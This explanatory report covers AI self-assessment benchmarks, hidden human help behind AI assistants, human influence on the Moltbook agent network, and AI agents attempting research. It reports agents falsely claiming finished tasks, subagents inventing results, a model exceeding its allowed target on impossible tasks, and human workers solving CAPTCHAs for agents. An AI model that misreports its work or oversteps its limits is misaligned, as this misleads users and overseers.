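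A trained self-report can beat a simple probe. On mathematics, Yang and colleagues' probes scored 0.70 and 0.71, while the models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a probe had an AUROC of 0.55 and the trained model had 0.69. More elaborate probes do better. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) reports 0.95 to 0.96 for a probe that uses the model's activity across a whole answer.

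Agolli argues against rewarding a model whenever its answers and self-assessments agree, because it can achieve agreement by making either one worse, for example by approving everything it writes. He also argues against deleting every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. In his invented example, the self-assessment correctly judges 920 of 1,000 conclusions, but the agent's other processes have already discarded most of the bad ones. The self-assessment rejects 101 of the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep, and 57 of these are good, so it is better to send all 101 for checking than to delete them. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown a current system to work this way.

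### Learning from users who may be wrong

Once an agent is in use, it often has to learn about its mistakes from its users, who may be wrong or say nothing. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn about themselves from such feedback without changing their weights. Each of 18 models worked through 50 sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions drawn from 20 subjects. A simulated user responded to every answer, but was an expert in only three subjects and sometimes accepted wrong answers in the others. After each session, the model estimated its accuracy in each subject, and its score was 1 minus the average error of these estimates.

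For 15 of the 18 models, estimates based on the history were worse than estimates made without it. GLM-5's score fell from 0.90 to 0.57 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.74 to 0.71.

At least the strongest models could do the arithmetic. When Yin and colleagues labelled every answer correctly as right or wrong, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.995. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the scores fell to 0.715 and 0.760. A model that is right 93% of the time would score about 0.74 if it accepted every flipped label as true, so these two probably did little to correct for unreliable feedback.

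Missing feedback mattered more than false feedback. Counting the positive responses in each subject across all sessions gave an average score of 0.85. Correcting the false responses raised this to 0.89, and filling in the missing ones raised it to 1.

A session has only two or three questions per subject, so even the actual accuracies are rough. In a separate test, subject-by-subject counts predicted later performance better than a single overall average in only two of six set-ups. An agent with little experience may do better to keep one estimate of its general reliability than to guess which subjects it is good at.

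### Whether the newest models judge themselves better

Results on recent models are mixed. In LADDER, several of them underestimated their accuracy when asked for it without any history, while two of the small older models overestimated theirs.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Average error of its estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | +25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | −23 points |
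| GPT-5.5 | 93% | −6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | −68 points |

Part of this is unavoidable, since a model that is right 93% of the time can overestimate itself by at most 7 points. A single correction would fix most of DeepSeek's large error. After Yin and colleagues removed each model's overall bias, DeepSeek's estimates for individual subjects were about as accurate as GPT-5.5's.

These estimates cover school and university subjects, so they don't conflict with the overconfidence about individual coding tasks. A model could underrate its overall ability in chemistry and still be too confident in each answer.

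*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a much broader set of abilities. The best model slightly outscored the average of each group of people overall, but most models fell well short of people at monitoring their own thinking and knowing themselves. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show whether models released since spring 2026 are better. The self-awareness score is also only a rough measure of how well a model judges its own competence. One part tests whether a model keeps naming the same favourite ice cream. Another asks models whether they know how to solve questions they have just tried. A model that always answers yes gets a score equal to its accuracy, so better problem-solving alone can raise the result.

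Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6. A model can hallucinate less by knowing more facts or by declining to answer more questions, but only the second requires it to recognise what it doesn't know.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond the target they are allowed to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If this result holds outside OpenAI's own test, it matters more for safety than a small gain in calibration. But a model can respect a boundary without predicting that it would fail at the task. To show better self-assessment, OpenAI would also have to ask Astra to estimate its chance of success before each task and compare the estimates with the results.

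## Personal assistants with people behind them

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a small model passed the problems it couldn't solve to a larger one. A company can instead pass problems its software can't solve to people, which is called human fallback. Several companies that sell personal assistants do this, mostly for phone calls. It gets more tasks done, but users who don't know about it will credit the software with work that people did.

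### Meta's test of human callers

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, shops and books travel. Meta soon added a feature that phones American businesses for users, for example to book a haircut or ask whether a shop has an item in stock.

Some of these calls went badly. One Meta employee wrote that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that Muse was an AI. Meta tried to solve such problems by letting Muse pass calls to human contractors, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta turned this option on for half of its employees, who could opt out.

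This was an internal test, and neither Reuters nor the news site 404 Media found that contractors had placed calls for the public. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), the 404 Media report, quotes the internal announcement, which described a confidential product that had not yet launched. Koebler says it is unclear how often calls went to a person or what triggered the switch.

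Employees objected mainly on privacy grounds. One tester learned only after a call that a person had made it, and worried about information shared on the assumption that only the AI would handle it. Another employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill, said the transcript showed the contractor making a racist reference.

A vice-president in Meta's AI division admitted "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and said Meta had rolled the feature back for now. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive". He said the test was meant to gather feedback so that Meta could add safety and privacy protections, and that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. The posts reporters saw may not be a fair sample of what employees thought.

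The vice-president also wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. For calls by the AI she mentioned only a "lower percentage", so outsiders can't tell how well the feature worked without the contractors. Some of the AI's failures may also have had little to do with its skill. An insurer that hangs up on every AI would hang up on a better model too, unless it passed for a person.

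### Earlier assistants with human help

Meta had tried something similar a decade earlier, when it was still called Facebook. Its assistant M worked inside the Messenger app, and media reports later estimated that people did about 70% of its tasks. Siegler (2026), in *Meta Muse is People*, suggests that, unlike then, people now believe AI can do these tasks autonomously. If he is right, hidden human help misleads users more today than it did then.

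Google's Duplex, a system for booking restaurants and appointments by phone, has better figures. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, recounts what Google and the press reported about it in 2019. About a quarter of calls began with a person, and 15% of the calls that began with the AI later needed one. The AI therefore handled about 64% of all calls alone.

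If Google gave people the harder calls from the start, Duplex could handle less than the 85% of calls that the second figure alone suggests.

### Disclosed help, undisclosed help and alleged fraud

Fallback is disclosed if users know, before they hand over a task, that a person may do it, and undisclosed if they don't. Fraud is more serious because it involves deceiving people to get their money, for example by lying to investors about how much of the work is automated. The amount of human work doesn't determine which category a case falls into, since a company can be honest about a service in which people do nearly everything.

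Several start-ups openly defend human help as part of what they sell. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, summarises a CNBC report on three of them:

- Dazzle, which the former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer runs, uses AI to find services for its customers and pays people to check the suggestions and take over tasks that the software can't do confidently.
- Duckbill splits tasks into small pieces that people can do reliably, and lets other companies connect their own agents to its workers.
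- Wajo uses people for phone calls and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated systems out.

Wajo's second use shows that a website's operators, like the customer, can be wrong about who is acting. When a person solves the puzzle and the agent then carries on, the website has let in the kind of visitor the puzzle was meant to keep out.

In *Your human + AI task execution engine*, Duckbill says that AI does the research and prepares the call, and a trained specialist phones, waits on hold and negotiates. In an example from Duckbill's *The Human API*, AI looks up a salon, a person does everything on the phone, and AI later updates the customer's calendar.

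But Duckbill's customers include companies that build other agents, and the people who use those agents may never have heard of Duckbill. In a demonstration on an earlier version of its website, *The real world doesn't have an API. Yet*, an assistant seeking an airline refund displays the message "This task requires a human to complete". In the later version, *The real world doesn't have an API. We built one*, the message is "Needs a phone call to finish". The later version also shows a sample of the result that Duckbill sends back to an agent. It includes the outcome, a confirmation number and the number of attempts, but not whether a person or a model made the call. Duckbill's *Now available via MCP* promises a full log of each task, so the agent's developer may be able to find out, but the user still depends on the developer to pass this on.

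When Meta announced the test, it told employees that Muse could hand requests to people, but at least one tester didn't know that this was happening on a particular call. A general notice doesn't identify which requests people will handle, so it is of limited use to someone who would let a stranger book a haircut but not a medical appointment.

#### The case against Nate's founder

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, brought a civil case. The account below is based on their allegations.

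In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger told investors the app could "transact online without human intervention", when its automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. He allegedly raised more than $40 million.

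The SEC's civil complaint (2025) describes an investment fund that made sensible checks. A fund employee bought something through the app, and the purchase appeared to succeed. The employee also asked how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger allegedly replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC alleges that people were then completing virtually all orders by hand.

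The test purchase couldn't have exposed this, because an order filled by hand looks the same to the buyer. The SEC also alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete their orders promptly. An internal dashboard showed the automation rate, but prosecutors allege that he restricted access to it.

A shopper may not care whether a person or software completes an order, but an investor does, because a company that pays people to do it needs more workers as orders grow. According to prosecutors, Saniger had his engineers build simple bots in autumn 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached. From then on, software completed some of the orders, but the SEC describes it as much less advanced than the AI he had advertised.

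According to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. This is the latest reported step in the criminal case, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

### How fallback hides ability

Suppose an assistant receives 100 tasks. The AI completes 60, and people take over the other 40 and complete 96% of them, or 38.4 on average. The user sees a success rate of 98.4%.

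In general, if the AI completes a share a of the tasks and people complete a share h of the rest, the user sees

s = a + h(1 − a).

When h is 0.96, the user sees almost the same result whether the AI is good or bad.

| Tasks the AI completes | Tasks passed to people | Success rate the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 40% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 99.6% |

Tripling the AI's success rate raises the visible rate by only 2.4 points. A user who gives the assistant a few tasks a week would probably never notice the difference, but the company would, because it needs seven times as many people in the first row as in the last.

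Knowing that people help doesn't solve this problem. A user could calculate the AI's share with a = (s − h)/(1 − h), but the result depends heavily on h, which the user can only guess. If the visible rate is 98.4% and the user assumes that people complete 95% of what they receive, the AI's share comes out at 68%. If the user assumes 97%, it comes out at 47%.

### What a handover requires

The 98.4% success rate also depends on every failure reaching a person. If the agent wrongly reports 10 of its 40 failures as finished, people receive only 30 tasks and complete 28.8 of them. The true success rate is then 88.8%, and ten users wrongly believe their tasks are done. This example assumes that the agent misreports 25% of its failures. In the customer-service conversations that Advani examined, agents claimed success in 36% of theirs.

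One solution is for the agent to recognise that it will fail and ask for help. According to Shivam, Google's research paper on Duplex describes a system with this ability. Similarly, in Duckbill's sample code, the customer's own agent sends a disputed insurance claim to human operators once it gets stuck. This works well when the obstacle is obvious, as when an insurer hangs up, but much less well when the agent fails to detect its own mistake.

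Mayer gave CNBC an example of such a mistake. A Dazzle customer wanted a new roof, a repaired window and a glass table top. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and began to consider whether the table top would fit the window. A person spotted the error and took over. The AI might not have asked for help on its own, because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

The alternative is for someone to watch the agent. Google's operators supervised Duplex in real time whenever it took on a new kind of task, until it performed well enough. This catches mistakes that the agent misses, but a person who listens to a three-minute call could have made the call in the same time. So live supervision makes more sense as a temporary stage than as a permanent way to run a service.

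When no one supervises an agent, the first person to notice a problem may be a stranger. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a man in Bengaluru who asked Faff, an assistant on WhatsApp, to book a courier. The delivery worker complained to the customer that the AI was calling every minute and that he couldn't do his work. The errand also led to bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund. When an agent keeps calling instead of asking for help, a person takes over late and has extra bookings to cancel.

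A company can also send certain kinds of task to people automatically, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgment. Duckbill says it does this with phone calls. This is dependable, but if the AI never makes a call, the company gets no evidence about which calls the AI could handle. Similarly, when models declined coding contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, they got no evidence about whether they could have completed them.

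OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, handed control back to the user when it got stuck. The user then had to finish the job, but could see where the agent's ability ended, and no contractor saw the user's data. Operator still had to notice that it was stuck.

### Whether the help is worth its costs

The companies' best argument is that customers want the task done. Wajo's chief executive told CNBC that people will stop using agents that can't complete their tasks, which is surely right. Someone who is owed a refund gains very little from an agent that works without human help but fails to get the money.

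Duckbill claims that AI alone fails at 63% of complex real-world tasks, and that its service completes 93% of the same kinds of task. If the AI completes the same 37% in both cases, people complete 56 of every 63 tasks it fails, or 89%. But Duckbill sells the service, and it doesn't explain how it chose the tasks or measured the results. The errands it advertises include collecting dry cleaning, which no language model can do without sending someone. A large gap on such errands would reveal little about how well AI handles phone calls.

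Human help could also make the AI better over time. Duckbill says it uses data from completed tasks to teach its models how the physical world works. If so, help from people now might reduce how much help the AI needs later, though the company gives no figures for this.

Using human callers reduces users' privacy, though how much depends on the task. If a contractor calls a clinic for a patient, the receptionist would have heard about the patient's problem either way, but the contractor is an additional person whom the patient didn't choose, and may see more of the patient's conversation with the agent than the call requires. Meta had advertised Muse partly on its security, including a separate virtual computer for each agent, and employees pointed out that human callers undercut that claim.

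Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their workers, and Mayer says she looks for discreet people who can "forget" what they learn. When Meta told its employees that its contractors had received a lot of training, one employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Careful hiring helps, but showing workers less is safer. For example, a worker calling to book a haircut needs a name, the service and some free times, not the rest of the user's messages.

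Users who agree to share their data with workers still don't know what the AI can do alone. They may find out only when the company closes its call centre or demand outgrows the staff. The service's success rate is also poor evidence that AI can safely take on similar work elsewhere.

A company could keep its human helpers and still publish how many tasks of each kind the AI finishes alone. The Duplex figures come fairly close. But Perplexity told the news site TechCrunch only that people provided "occasional support" for its shopping agent, not how often. When TechCrunch used the agent to buy toothpaste, the first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours.

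Companies have a reason not to publish how often their AI succeeds without human help. One Meta employee warned colleagues that using human callers could lead to news coverage along the lines of "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans". Publishing a success rate for the AI alone would risk the same coverage, especially for a company whose competitors report only the combined rate for AI and humans.

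## Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. Any human help there came mainly from the agents' owners, whereas the people who help a commercial assistant usually work for the company that sells it. The public read the posts without knowing how much of the content people had planned or written.

### A forum that people could only watch

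Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. According to Storyboard18's *Moltbook explained*, the developer Matt Schlicht modelled it on Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but people can only read it. Agents reach it through OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that runs on the owner's computer and activates the agent on a schedule.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. Some debated whether they were conscious, and some founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* quotes one agent's complaint that people were taking screenshots of its conversations and another's manifesto for a "total purge" of humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

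The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or roughly 88 each. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". He also told Fortune that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

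The number of registered agents was misleading, given how many belonged to each owner. But people didn't necessarily write the posts, since one person can leave 88 agents running unattended. Most of the registered agents also seem to have done nothing. A study of the first two weeks found that only 55,932 had posted or commented, less than 4% of the claimed total.

### Telling people from timers

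*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) is the best-known attempt to work out which agents people were prompting. Its method relies on OpenClaw's schedule, which Li says wakes an agent at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post whenever they have an idea will make the timing less regular.

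Li measured how regularly each author posted using the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between the author's posts divided by the average gap.

Suppose one agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8 hours. The average is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is 0.14 hours, so the CoV is about 0.04. Another agent's gaps are 0.5, 1, 12, 0.2 and 6.3 hours. The average is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is 4.58 hours, so the CoV is about 1.15. The two agents post equally often, but only the second looks as if someone is prompting it.

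Li calculated the CoV for the 9,838 authors with at least five posts.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares leave out 82% of the authors in the data, who posted too rarely to be classified. The "human-influenced" group is a little over half of the classified authors but less than a tenth of all authors. The measure also excludes comments, which far outnumber posts on Moltbook.

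### Where the famous posts came from

Li searched for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
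| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the themes' first authors could be classified, and 15.3% of all classified authors counted as autonomous. Four classified authors picked at random would all be non-autonomous about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so this result is weak evidence that people started the themes.

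The drops after the shutdown don't show whether people were driving these themes either. Li treats a drop of more than half as a sign that a theme depended on people, but thinks "my human" posts fell because the shutdown disrupted Moltbook's suggestions to agents, which included sharing "something you helped your human with today". News coverage was also shifting to other topics, and agents may write less about a topic when they read less about it.

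Li found the wording of some posts suspicious too. The first consciousness post compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li considered more consistent with careful human writing, but a language model can easily write such a post. Storyboard18 quotes an X user who said his agent designed the faith Crustafarianism while he slept. He may be right, or he may have said it for attention, and we can't tell which from the timing of the agent's posts.

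Li cites more direct evidence against some of the viral material. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of posts known to come from people, so the study mainly checks its method against the shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and cancelled every agent's login. When it returned on 3 February, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li concludes that the agents being prompted by people came back first.

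The 36.9% in this comparison doesn't match the 54.8% in the main results, though 87.7% is well above both. The comparison also conflicts with Li's account elsewhere of who returned first. There, Li reports that the share of authors who looked autonomous rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before their owners re-engaged.

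Scheduled agents couldn't resume until their owners logged them in again, so how soon an agent returned depended on how soon its owner noticed. Owners who notice quickly may also prompt their agents more often, which would give Li's conclusion some support, but an owner can watch an agent closely without telling it what to post.

The shutdown may also have created the irregularity it was used to test. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for nine days, not counting one 44-hour break in the middle, its CoV would be 1.13 and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Any agent that posted both before the shutdown and in the first six hours after it would have this long gap in its record, however it was run.

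Even the length of the break is uncertain. Li's start and end times are 68 hours apart, but another passage gives a start date consistent with 44 hours. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, when Moltbook was supposedly offline. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and using AI tools for much of the data collection and analysis, and warns that errors may remain.

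### Other reasons for irregular posting

An agent that decides for itself whether to post will often skip a turn. If it wakes on a perfect schedule and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, the CoV of its gaps is close to

√(1 − p).

An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of about 0.71, which Li's method classes as unclear. To count as autonomous, it has to post more than three quarters of the time. An agent that considers each time whether it has anything to say therefore looks less autonomous than one that always posts, which is awkward for a measure of autonomy.

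Missing data have the same effect, because losing a post turns two gaps into one longer gap. Li's collection of 226,938 posts up to 10 February must have missed many, although Li describes it as complete. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 posts about a token-trading scheme on 9 February alone in *MoltNet*.

Posting can also be irregular because owners switch their computers off. An agent on a laptop that is open from nine to five might post at nine, one and five each day. The gaps of 4, 4 and 16 hours give a CoV of 0.71, even if nobody prompts it. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that activity peaked during American and European business hours, and takes it to mean that people often triggered the posts. They may have, but some of the peak could come from agents running only while their owners' computers were on.

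Fully automated accounts can also be extremely irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their 40-day study. The most active agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which no person could manage, yet 99 of the 100 had a CoV above 0.7 because they acted in rapid bursts separated by pauses. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence that a person is operating an account, although these figures don't show how many accounts Li misclassified, because they include comments and use a lower cut-off than Li's.

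Li also compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence, the content of the posts and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Promotional language, for instance, might suggest that a person wanted to sell something. Neither sign was significantly related to timing, and both associations were close to zero (Cramér's V of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li interprets this as evidence that the three signs measure different aspects of human influence. They could also fail to measure it, since Li had introduced content and account type as checks that should reflect human influence if timing did.

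### Who chose what a regular agent posted

Regular posting is also ambiguous. The median "autonomous" author posted 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six posts that a four-hour schedule would allow at one post per waking. Many of these authors were probably on some other schedule, and some may have been simple scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a check every 30 minutes rather than every four hours.

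A post on Moltbook could come about in several ways, and timing can only roughly tell them apart. Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may be carrying out someone's detailed plan.

| How the post came about | Who shaped the content | Likely timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person used an exposed login to post as the agent | That person | Any |
| The owner told the agent to post about a topic | Mostly the owner | Irregular |
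| The owner ran a script across many accounts | Mostly the owner | Bursts or fixed gaps |
| A timer woke an agent with a personality its owner wrote | The owner, the platform and the model | Regular if it rarely skips |
| A timer woke an agent with default settings | The platform and the model | Regular if it rarely skips |

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this file matters by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer started each agent's roughly 400 sessions. Five of the agents had the same model and settings except for their personality files.

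The agent with the default file averaged 92 words per post or comment. "Oracle", which the researchers told to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9, and "Explainer" averaged 261. "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. The researchers ran only one agent for each personality, and the prompt that woke the agents included an instruction to follow the file, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, people had decided much of how these agents would behave before the agents started running.

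*When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes from such files that Moltbook's agents are "not fully autonomous" and work more like programmable personas. How autonomous they are depends on the question. If autonomy means operating without human involvement, an owner who writes a file and leaves the agent alone for a week has given it considerable autonomy. But the reaction in January was mostly about whether language models left to themselves would invent a religion or turn against people. If a file tells an agent to act as a prophet, even regular sermons are poor evidence of what it would do without that instruction.

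The platform's developers shaped the posts too. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instructions over 40 days. They found that agents reacted quickly to hard limits and to steps on the checklist they followed each time they became active. The agents mostly ignored general advice, such as "upvote good posts", until the developers added it to the checklist.

### Studies that treat the agents as autonomous

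Many researchers have studied Moltbook as a society of AI agents without separating out human influence. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) write that Moltbook has "no human users in the interaction loop". They found that agents hardly adapted to one another or to feedback. Feng, Huang and colleagues found that agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and compare this to how people respond to social rewards.

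The two findings conflict, though the studies measured different things. Human involvement makes both harder to interpret. An owner who sees a post do well may tell the agent to write more, which would make the agent appear to respond to upvotes. An owner's fixed personality file could also make an agent look unresponsive to its neighbours.

The same problem affects comparisons with human communities. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums, such as a few accounts producing much of the activity. They attribute these patterns to the agents' collective behaviour, but if people were behind many of the busiest accounts, some of the resemblance might come from those people. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check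 whether all the accounts were non-human.

Li argues that tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another beneath the staged posts. This is very likely true, since nobody could have typed millions of comments by hand. Most of this activity was much duller than the posts that made the news. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, that comments shared very few words with the posts they answered, and that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts.

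Some posts look more like conversation. When token-trading posts flooded the site, Feng, Huang and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the spam in communities devoted to other subjects. About a third of these were complaints. The researchers believe the agents complained without prompting, but annoyed owners could have told them to.

The dull comments aren't reliable evidence of how agents behave unprompted either. In Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script was working through a list. Although the accounts belonged to agents and posted automatically, Li concluded that a person had set out to flood the site.

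## AI agents doing AI research

Claims about AI agents in research, like the posts on Moltbook, raise the question of how much people contributed. Research is easier to check in one respect, because a scientist who has spent months on a problem can tell whether an agent made progress on it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders knew the question unusually well.

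### Two unpublished questions

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model started with, for a kind of model that makes predictions from tables.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold that Moltbook's agents use. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, its own virtual computer and web access. It could hand work to subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

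The agents did the practical work well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. Among the researchers' collaborators, 9 of the 11 who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors still rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other one 1 out of 6.

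### What people did during the test

Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents completed the engineering "without human help", and their record of the runs shows that this is nearly true. People chose the questions, set the budgets, supplied logins and prepared the scaffold, but didn't hint at promising approaches. They also added an instruction to explore for 48 hours before writing, after agents in pilot runs committed to an approach too early. A subagent could overrule this instruction.

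People stepped in three times once the main runs had begun:

- They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions. The patched scaffold then restarted one agent 14 times and the other 5 times.
- They extended the five-day deadline by a day, after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject".
- They asked for a rewrite, because the papers were so hard to follow.

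A person decided that the work needed the extra day and the rewrite for clarity. This help can make an agent look more capable than it is, so it would matter a great deal if the papers had been good, but it matters less here because it can't explain why they were rejected. The bug could have contributed to the failures, since the agent lost some of the information it had built up with each restart. But the agent with 14 restarts failed in much the same way as the agent with 5.

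### The agents' own reviews found the faults

Both experts thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, took the failures as decisive, and moved on to something less ambitious. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

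The agents' reviewer had raised many of the same objections.

| The expert's criticism | The agent's final review of its own paper |
| --- | --- |
| The personality traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case" |
| A central measure is "potentially circular" | A fixed list of words may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| A few failed signals don't show that none would work | Six failed statistics do not "establish no advantage" |
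| The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what researchers already believed |

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never accepted a draft. A reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record, so the rejections alone don't show good self-assessment. To measure how well it can tell good papers from bad ones, the researchers would need to have it review some good papers too. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rated "Reject" and "Strong Reject".

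The agents responded to these reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. GPT-5.5 behaved similarly on the blocked tasks that Chen and colleagues gave it, often identifying an obstacle without acting on it properly. The agents could not give up without producing a paper, which may be why one of them ended with a negative result. But they had the means to start again, as both left more than half their model budget unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

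The papers reported their results honestly. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught the problem each time.

### How much two rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

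A more serious gap is that nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question and the same six days. The original papers took months of work and far more computing time. A person working to the agents' deadline might also have written a weak paper, but probably wouldn't have left half the budget unused, as the agents did.

The choice of model and scaffold doesn't seem to explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a more realistic data set, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

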